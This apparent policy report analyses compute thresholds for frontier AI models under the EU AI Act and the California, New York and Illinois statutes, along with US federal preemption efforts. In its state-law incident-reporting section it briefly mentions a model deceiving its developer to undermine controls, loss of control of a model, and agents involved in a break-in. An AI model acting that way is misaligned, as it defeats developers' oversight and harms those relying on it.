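Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They wanted every provider to report both figures, with the geometric mean (the square root of their product) as the official total. A provider with estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25 would have an official total of 9.5 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

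The Commission's rule is looser. A provider may use any method, as long as it documents its assumptions and judges its figure to be accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24, the true total could therefore be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. With an error of at most 30%, a model must be under the threshold if the provider reports less than about 7.7 × 10^24, and over it if the provider reports more than about 1.43 × 10^25. Between those two figures, a provider can follow the rules and still report a total on the wrong side of the threshold.

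A provider whose best estimate is 1.03 × 10^25 has to notify the Commission even though the true total may well be lower, because the margin of error doesn't raise the threshold. But the provider chooses the estimation method, and two methods used in good faith can give results that differ by more than 30%. If one puts the model above the threshold and the other puts it below, the provider needs a good reason for trusting the lower figure, and the Commission can ask for that reason.

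### Which operations count

The formulas can't be applied until someone decides which operations count as training. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it includes more, because a recital of the AI Act covers activities meant to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic data (training material written by an AI model). As a general rule, providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

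| Activity | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the models that a developer merges into the final one | Yes |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Testing the model, including for dangerous abilities | No |
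| Training a larger model that teaches the final one | No |
| Training a separate model that scores the final one's answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data can push a model near the threshold over it. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then uses the model to generate 10 trillion tokens of new text. Generation needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer keeps the best tenth of the text and trains the model on it, which adds another 6 × 10^23. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

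If the Commission counted only the text that the developer kept, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24. It also counts the rejected text because the developer had to generate all the text to find the best. If the text were publicly accessible, generating it wouldn't count, since nobody can reliably tell public synthetic data from other public data. Erben and colleagues would also have left out any synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, but that is hard to reconcile with the recital.

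Reinforcement learning counts because it changes the parameters. It also requires the model to make many attempts at a problem, which may use most of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself to learn the board game Go, an extreme case. Choosing one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took about 10^11, so leaving out the games would omit more than 99% of the compute. The Commission has no separate rule for attempts made during reinforcement learning, but its general rule and its treatment of private synthetic data suggest that they count.

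Developers also merge models, for instance by averaging the parameters of two versions. Suppose a firm trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two copies, trains each copy on different material with another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and merges them. The total is 9 × 10^24 if the base model's compute counts once and 1.5 × 10^25 if it counts twice. Erben and colleagues would count it once. The Commission requires developers to include the compute used to produce merged parameters, but doesn't address compute that the merged models share. Counting it once is surely the better reading, because the firm performed those operations only once.

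The compute used in a discarded training run, unlike that used to generate a discarded sample, doesn't count toward a model's total. If a developer uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP on experiments to find a good method and 8 × 10^24 on the final run, the total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The experiments improved the model only through what the developer's staff learned from them. This rule leaves out a lot of computation, but counting experiments would be worse, because a laboratory's experiments inform many models and there is no obvious way to divide the compute among those models.

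Updates after release also add to the total. A model released at 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold with its third update if each update took 3 × 10^23.

### When another firm modifies the model

Many firms take a finished model and train it further. The Commission treats such a firm as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

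A firm that modified Llama 3.1 405B would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to become a provider, and one that modified DeepSeek-V3 would have to use more than 1.1 × 10^24. Model size affects the compute for the original training and for the modification in the same proportion, so the rule in effect depends on the amount of data. Meta trained Llama on 15.6 trillion tokens, so a firm would have to train the same model on about 5.2 trillion more to pass the one-third mark. Hardly anyone modifies a model on that scale, and the Commission admits that the rule is mainly meant for the future.

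According to Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, an earlier draft from the AI Office proposed fixed amounts instead, a third of 10^22 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. A fixed amount is harder on firms that modify large models, because teaching a large model the same material takes more operations.

Fixed amounts remain as a fallback for firms that don't know the compute of the original model and can't estimate it. For a systemic-risk model, the limit is then a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. If a model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a firm that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. If the developer keeps the figure secret and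 a customer can't estimate it, the customer's limit is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixtieth as much.

The rule also seems to leave a gap just above the 10^25 threshold. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second firm used less than a third of the original compute, and the first firm didn't do the extra training. On the rule of thumb alone, neither has to notify the Commission. But the rule is only indicative, and the Commission can still look at how the modification changed the model.

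### Does compute still track capability?

A correct count is useful only if compute indicates something regulators care about. In early 2025, Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that training compute was becoming a weaker indicator. Developers had reportedly been disappointed by their largest pre-training runs and were getting better results from "reasoning" models, which use more computation on each answer. He thought the EU's threshold would miss this source of capability unless regulators interpreted "cumulative amount of computation" quite broadly.

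A few months later, the Commission broadened the count to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. This answers the part of Caputo's objection that concerns training. If a developer moves half its compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, the total stays the same. Erben and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, a share they wouldn't have predicted a year before. An EU count would include all of that post-training compute.

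Even a complete count can mislead if some operations improve a model much more than others. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of mathematical problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. Developers had previously needed models of around 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on the same test. A late stage of training on people's preferences raised the average score of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, from 58.2 to 61.2. That stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the total, so a regulator who looked only at FLOP would never notice it.

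These results are less damaging than they look. Erben and colleagues note that small models which do well on one kind of problem seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones across different subjects. Post-training that uses little compute also appears to work best on a model that has already had a lot of pre-training, so extensive pre-training remains a reasonable sign that a little post-training could have a large effect. The evidence is thin, though, and they describe the minimum amount of pre-training needed as an open question.

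Distillation is a harder case for defenders of the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities with much less compute. Suppose training the large model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generating the answers took 10^24, and training the small model took 2 × 10^24. The small model's official total is 3 × 10^24, which excludes the large model's training. There are practical reasons to exclude it, since one large model can be used to train hundreds of small ones, and the large model's developer may be a different company that publishes no figures. But much of the small model's ability comes from the computation left out, so its total is a poor guide to what it can do.

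The count excludes inference, the computation done when a model is used. Erben and colleagues accept this because the developer's customers often decide how long a model may work. They would count the same kind of computation when it happens during training. The boundary can be awkward, because if a developer saves a model's answers to customers and later trains on them, computation that began as inference would seem to become part of training.

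Ansari thinks this boundary is now in the wrong place. Besides longer reasoning, he points to software that lets a model use tools and keep a memory, and to compression that lets capable models run on ordinary computers. He concludes that the claim "training compute determines capability" is false for the most advanced models. He may be right, but few defenders of the threshold make that claim. Erben and colleagues say only that compute weakly predicts average performance over many tasks, and that it doesn't reliably predict performance on any one task.

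Defenders of the threshold say it is only a first filter, to be followed by capability tests. Tests would be a poor substitute for the threshold because they come too late and a small change in a question's wording can alter the score. Ansari accepts training compute as a first screen and objects only to relying on it alone.

The filter argument works well for models that the threshold catches by mistake, since the provider can rebut the presumption with some paperwork. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because the tests meant to correct the filter happen only if someone thinks to run them. The Commission can designate such a model, but only after finding it. Caputo expected the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, since an office with few staff can use it to decide where to look. If distillation and longer reasoning keep improving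 small models, the AI Office will need a routine way of testing models well below 10^25 FLOP, or models below the threshold will go untested.

### Checking a declared figure

The provider counts the compute, so the Commission needs a way to check the result. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought in 2025 that it was unclear how the Commission planned to do this. Erben and colleagues discuss several methods. Most would expose a provider that left out nine tenths of its compute, but few would help with a model close to the threshold.

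The easiest check is to compare estimates. If a provider reports a hardware-based figure, the Commission can ask for the number of parameters and tokens and calculate a second figure from those. It can make a third estimate from the training run's electricity use, because the AI Act requires providers to document energy consumption. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something was wrong. But the two main methods can differ by a factor of two even when the provider is honest, so a provider that used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24 would be well within the normal range. All the inputs come from the provider, so a provider that falsified them consistently would pass.

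Cloud companies' billing records are a more independent source. For the invented run, they would confirm the 5,000 chips and the 60 days, but not necessarily the utilisation. The run would come to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 100% utilisation, and between 5.1 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP over the usual range of 20% to 60%. Cloud companies can narrow this range by measuring data traffic between chips, but Erben and colleagues still regard the result as an upper limit.

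The Commission would also face legal obstacles because about three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe. It would need the help of other governments or would have to enforce EU law abroad. When a developer belongs to the same company as its cloud supplier, the records are hardly independent. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which a provider asks its cloud supplier for the data and submits them as proof.

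The Commission could also use scaling laws to estimate a model's compute from its performance. If a model performs much better than expected from its declared compute, the provider may have understated its compute or found a more efficient way to train, and either would be a good reason to examine the model. But this method is also far too coarse to settle a dispute near the threshold. One estimate is that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, the difference between 9 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is worth less than four months of progress, which is too small for any test score to detect.

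Employees know more than any of these methods can reveal, including the real utilisation and how much synthetic data the developer discarded. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for such reports. Chips that record the computation they perform in a form regulators can inspect would be better still, but the technology wasn't ready when Erben and colleagues wrote, and it would need cooperation from chipmakers and governments around the world.

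Erben and colleagues also pointed out that a regulator can't verify a provider's figures without access to the hardware. The Commission has since gained wide powers to inspect, including access to the computers that host a model, though it may have been trained on others. With training logs, the Commission could probably establish the utilisation of a particular run. But for a model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, testing the model and designating it on its capabilities may be quicker than proving that the provider's count was 5% too low.

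## California, New York and Illinois: a compute line combined with a revenue line

Three US states regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models, and all three use two thresholds: 10^26 operations of training compute, which is ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk, and $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that crosses the compute threshold has some duties. If it also crosses the revenue threshold, it has more, and the state can fine it for neglecting its duties.

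California enacted the first of the three laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December and a much-amended version in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a common template, and long passages of the three statutes are identical.

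### What counts as a frontier model and a large developer

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a program that only forecasts the weather wouldn't count, however much compute it used. New York's amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition.

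All three states count later training toward the compute threshold, as the EU does. The total includes the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer carries out afterward. But the statutes don't mention synthetic data and have no equivalent of the European Commission's annex on how to count compute, so a developer near the threshold has more room for interpretation than it would in the EU.

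In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations to do so. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with little compute is therefore not a frontier developer. The definition leaves the same kind of gap as the EU's rule on modified models, because two firms can together take a model over 10^26 operations without either using enough compute to qualify. Illinois words its definition slightly differently, but a court would probably read it the same way.

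A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. A firm therefore can't avoid the classification by putting its income in one subsidiary and its research in another. A small frontier developer also becomes a large one if a company with enough revenue buys control of it, but a minority investor's revenue doesn't count if the investor lacks control.

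### Crossing one line but not the other

The two thresholds give four combinations. The firms in this table are invented.

| Firm | Largest model | Revenue last year | Position under the three laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altamont AI | 4 × 10^26 | $3 billion | All duties, with penalties |
| Birchwood Labs | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | Basic duties, without the laws' civil penalties |
| Cardinal Stores | 3 × 10^24 | $20 billion | No duties |
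| Dunlin Software | 10^23 | $2 million | No duties |

Cardinal Stores is a retailer that trained a modest model for its own use. Its revenue is irrelevant because the revenue threshold applies only to firms that have crossed the compute threshold, and Cardinal has not. Limiting the revenue threshold in this way addresses the usual complaint that regulating by company size would catch large firms in other industries.

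Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 FLOP of computation would cost about $70 million, which a start-up with rich investors, such as Birchwood Labs, could pay before it had many customers. When Birchwood releases a frontier model, it must publish a short transparency report with the release date, the languages the model handles, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, it must not prevent employees responsible for managing such risks from reporting a serious danger, or punish them for doing so.

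Altamont AI has all of these duties and several more. It must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal use. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Altamont must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

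New York's law gives the reporting duties to every frontier developer. Some press reports, such as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, describe the law as applying only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* correctly separates the two groups.

The press version is more accurate on penalties. In all three statutes, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers that fail to publish a document, report an incident or follow their own framework. If Birchwood conceals an incident, it breaks the law, but the attorney general can't seek a civil penalty under that clause. In California, an employee could sue if Birchwood punished them for speaking up. Apart from that, the state would have to find another law that Birchwood had broken.

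Even a large developer has to report only some incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A model's deception of its own developer counts without an injury, but only if it undermines the developer's controls, materially increases catastrophic risk, and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was therefore probably not reportable unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

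### Who receives the reports and who enforces the laws

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
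| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Seeks civil penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

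If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer that only just qualifies as large, the maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU could fine the same company €15 million or more. New York's original Act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut both figures by 90% to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

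Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor to examine whether it has complied with the framework and transparency rules. This requirement starts in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit can't reveal that a firm has wrongly claimed to be below 10^26 operations, because such a firm doesn't have to hire an auditor.

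No state decides in advance whether a model is over the compute line. Developers in these states apply the definition themselves, whereas a provider in the EU has to send the Commission its estimate. National Law Review advises firms to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum. An attorney general who disagreed with a developer's figure of 9.5 × 10^25 would have to sue, and a court would decide. The states also can't designate a model below the line, as the Commission can. California and Illinois only encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

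### New York's register

New York has gone furthest in identifying its large developers. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming the company, its main owners and its contacts. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed and charge them for the cost of running the system. The statute doesn't require the statement to include training compute, though DIGIT can ask for more information.

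New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports, and companies have until 1 January to register. A week later, the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI law. DIGIT is new, and in September it made its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, who will help run the Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks.

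A state spokesperson wouldn't explain how New York would act against companies that failed to register. The statute lets DIGIT fine a company $1,000 for each day without a filing, after notice and a hearing, on top of any unpaid charges. A company that stayed off the register for a year would owe $365,000 in fines, a small sum for one with more than $500 million in revenue. Public embarrassment may matter more, since anyone will be able to see which well-known companies are missing from the list.

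No civil penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, and the other two laws aren't yet in force. None of the three appears to have been amended since October. Hochul signed a law that month to protect children who use chatbots, but it is separate from the RAISE Act. She has said she wants to build on the Act, and Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that her government is considering a requirement for emergency shut-off mechanisms.

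### One developer under three laws

Altamont AI would probably have to obey all three laws wherever it was based. New York's Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and few developers would give up customers there to avoid it.

Each statute's duties apply in addition to those in other laws, so complying with one state's law does not satisfy another's, and a developer that conceals one incident could face penalties in three states. The practical burden is lighter because the requirements overlap so much. Altamont can write one framework for all three states, since the statutes list the same ten subjects. It should follow New York's wording, which requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, whereas California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" them. It can also prepare a single incident report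 within 72 hours and send it to all three states. It will need an auditor only for Illinois.

All three laws allow a federal standard to replace some of their requirements, on different terms:

- California's Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal standard for incident reporting that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer that chooses the federal standard doesn't have to report to California separately.
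- New York has the same arrangement, but the developer must send DIGIT a copy of each federal report at the same time.
- Illinois accepts a suitable federal standard as compliance with its whole Act, as far as the developer meets that standard. To qualify, the standard has to include equivalent independent audits as well as incident reporting.

A developer that chooses to follow a federal standard but fails to meet it breaks the state law. These clauses let each state decide whether a federal rule is good enough, while the federal government has tried to displace state AI laws altogether.

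Two of the laws also use the compute threshold to divide authority between the state and its local governments. Illinois makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". This removes the subject from home rule, the constitutional power of many Illinois cities and counties to make their own laws. Chicago therefore can't regulate a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, but this clause doesn't prevent it from regulating one trained with 5 × 10^25. California overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Neither clause depends on revenue, so a city can't regulate Birchwood on these matters either, even though state law gives it only the basic duties.

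### Keeping the numbers current

Only the state legislatures can change the thresholds, because the figures are in the statutes. California has the most organised review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a firm could tell before training that the law would apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify this. It must also align its recommendation with any definition in federal law, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

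New York and Illinois require less. DIGIT will report each year from 2028 and the Illinois agency from 2029, and both reports must include any recommended changes to the law. DIGIT can also make rules to carry out the Act, including extra reporting requirements, but that power doesn't obviously extend to rewriting a definition the legislature enacted.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts California's yearly review with the European Commission's power to amend its threshold directly. It warns that legal definitions of a frontier model may diverge further, and it wants a federal body to develop a definition based on capabilities. The three states' definitions could easily diverge. If California raised its compute threshold to 10^27 operations and the others kept theirs, a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier model in New York and Illinois but not in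 California, where many of the developers are based.

If the compute line were instead left alone, the basic duties would apply to more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts at least 45 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. The revenue line would slow the spread of the expensive duties, because many of the developers newly crossing the compute line would presumably be smaller companies. The $500 million revenue line isn't adjusted for inflation, so it might eventually need its own update.

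### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Some critics would drop the model-based test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

The state laws give some support to this view. A safety framework mostly covers a company's conduct, such as how it guards its computers, who can stop a release and what its staff do with unreleased models. It is odd for such duties to depend on whether one training run exceeded 10^26 operations. A company with $3 billion in revenue could train ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each and have none of these duties, even if it stored all ten on the same poorly guarded computers. A test based on the firm would cover this company, even if better methods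 later let it build more capable models with less compute.

For a while the choice hardly mattered. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a compute threshold automatically exempts smaller developers because training above it costs too much for them. Caputo adds that regulators could identify the leading companies by tracking chips and energy, because pre-training needed so much of both. In early 2025 he thought this assumption was weakening. If he was right, a compute threshold will miss more of the capable models that large firms build.

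But small firms will also be able to build capable models, which a test based on the firm would miss. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

The legislature implicitly replies that there will be time to act, because the largest companies will usually reach a dangerous capability first. Pistillo and colleagues cite a nine-month doubling time for algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a capability that first takes 10^26 operations would take 10^25 about two and a half years later. SB 53 took effect a few months after the governor signed it, and the RAISE Act will have taken about a year, so a legislature could just about keep up if it began promptly. Distillation could shorten the time available, because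 a small firm that trains on a large model's answers may not have to wait for better algorithms.

New York's original Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and also models distilled from a frontier model at a cost above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amendment removed the distillation category before it took effect. A distilled model that took 3 × 10^24 operations and cost $6 million would therefore have been a frontier model under the original text but isn't one now. Even under the original text, the Act's duties applied only to a developer that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models.

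That total tested the firm by its spending, which seems a better measure than revenue for this purpose. A laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing has no revenue, so the state laws class it with Birchwood, although its research programme may be larger than those of most companies above the line. A spending threshold would identify it. But accountants already calculate revenue, whereas a company could dispute which salaries and chips count as AI research.

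Defenders of firm-based regulation can also reply that small firms are least able to comply, and that a heavy burden might drive them out and leave only a few large ones. This is a good reason to exempt Birchwood from audits and quarterly summaries, but a much weaker reason to exempt it from penalties for concealing a dangerous incident, because a report to the state needs little more than a date and a short description.

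The two tests now work in sequence, but a state could apply them separately. It could give the full duties to any firm that spends heavily on AI research, whatever the size of its models, and enforceable basic duties to any firm that trains a model above 10^26. This would cover both the rich company with ten models just under the line and Birchwood. A small firm with a dangerous model well below 10^26 would still be outside the law, and the state could not identify the danger from the firm's accounts or compute. The state would need a way to evaluate such a model and the power to bring it under the law if the evaluation found it dangerous.

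## The United States: the federal claim to the same models

Congress has never passed a law on the training of frontier AI models, so the strictest American rules come from California, New York and Illinois. The federal government has claimed authority over the same models since 2023, first through executive orders and more recently through bills that would displace parts of the state laws.

### The first federal line

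President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required any company training a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its tests for dangerous abilities. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips working on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

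Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry to judge whether it can meet national defence needs. The Act was enough to support a reporting requirement, though critics thought this stretched the law. It would have been a much weaker basis for licensing models or stopping a training run. The order did not override state law, so a state could have demanded the same reports.

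The main weakness of Biden's order was that another president could revoke it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports, but it hadn't adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order's compute threshold survived, with the same number and unit, in the three state laws, which a president can't revoke.

### What a president can do about state laws

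Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it, and so does a regulation that an agency makes under a statute. An executive order instructs the government's own officials and does not preempt state law by itself. Supporters of preemption therefore went to Congress first, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

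Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that December. It required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to contest such laws in court. The task force can sue a state, but the state's law stays in force unless a judge blocks it. The order suggests arguments, including that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules.

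Neither argument looks strong against the frontier-model laws. New York's law affects developers based in California, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The conflict argument depends on a conflicting federal rule, and no federal rule covers frontier models. The task force might do better with a free-speech argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, and the frontier-model laws also make companies publish information they might prefer to withhold. A state would answer that a safety framework describes a company's procedures and doesn't require the company to take a position on a political controversy.

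So far the Justice Department has sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, rather than over a frontier-model law. Elon Musk's company xAI also sued over the Colorado act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The article reviews a year of federal attempts at preemption and mentions no suit against California, New York or Illinois over their frontier-model laws, and none appears to have become public by early December.

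The administration also has other ways to put pressure on states. The December order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, voted to seek comment on a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such power. Even if the FTC is right, its argument mainly concerns laws that require changes to a model's truthful answers, and the frontier laws don't require that.

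A February 2026 letter from the White House to the majority leader of Utah's Senate may have had more effect than any of this. In it, the White House called HB 286 "unfixable". The bill, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, used the same compute and revenue thresholds as the three state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Fiefia has since beaten a sitting senator in the Republican primary and plans to reintroduce the bill. The administration can discourage a state from passing a law even without the power to override it, though this works best in states that its own party governs.

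### A benchmark that companies cannot read

In June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as an order on AI security. Biden's order had published the compute threshold that triggered reporting. The new order sets up voluntary reviews and identifies models by their capabilities, using a classified benchmark.

The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret. A public test of a model's ability to attack power stations would show attackers which weaknesses worry the government most. Developers could also game it more easily. And officials can revise a secret benchmark as soon as they learn of a new attack method.

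Some firms also gain from this arrangement. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that excels at translation but is poor at everything dangerous. The company would have had to report the model under Biden's order. A capability benchmark would not cover the model, which is fairer if the government is concerned about danger rather than size.

A company can work out months in advance whether a model will cross a published compute line, but it learns where it stands against a secret benchmark only after it has trained the model and spent the money. It also can't easily show that the benchmark is badly designed, or that a rival's similar model got gentler treatment. A large company may have contacts in Washington and staff with security clearances who can give it some idea of the standard. A start-up probably has neither, so secrecy favours large companies.

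These burdens are tolerable while the reviews are voluntary. They would be much heavier if crossing the benchmark could take a product off the market. That can happen suddenly, as it did the same month, when a letter from the Commerce Department suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The federal government had published no figure for when a model might be open to suspension, so a developer like Anthropic had none to plan around.

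A compute threshold alone wouldn't solve this problem, because a government will always want to act against a dangerous model that falls below it. The European Union publishes its criteria for such cases along with its threshold, and it hears the provider's arguments. A US agency could use a classified test in a similar procedure, as long as the firm had a right to be heard and a judge with the necessary clearance could see the test.

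### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It was a discussion draft, a text for public comment that the House can't yet vote on. The 269-page draft covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

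On 23 July the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains that it turns one part of the June draft into a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the House referred it to its committees on energy and commerce and on science. The draft and the bill are therefore stages of one project, and criticism of "the Obernolte–Trahan bill" may refer to either.

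The June draft already used the states' terms, including "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which are listed in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The sponsors proposed transparency rules, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations to check developers' work. In return, the draft would have restricted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

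The draft divided authority by activity, not by compute. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a federal regime for frontier model development that largely leaves deployment to the states. It also rightly questions where development ends and deployment begins. For example, a state might require chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users. That rule regulates deployment, but the only reliable way to comply may be to train the model differently, which is development. Lawyers could dispute for years which government has the power to make such a rule. A line at 10^26 operations would leave much less room for dispute, at least for models well above or below it.

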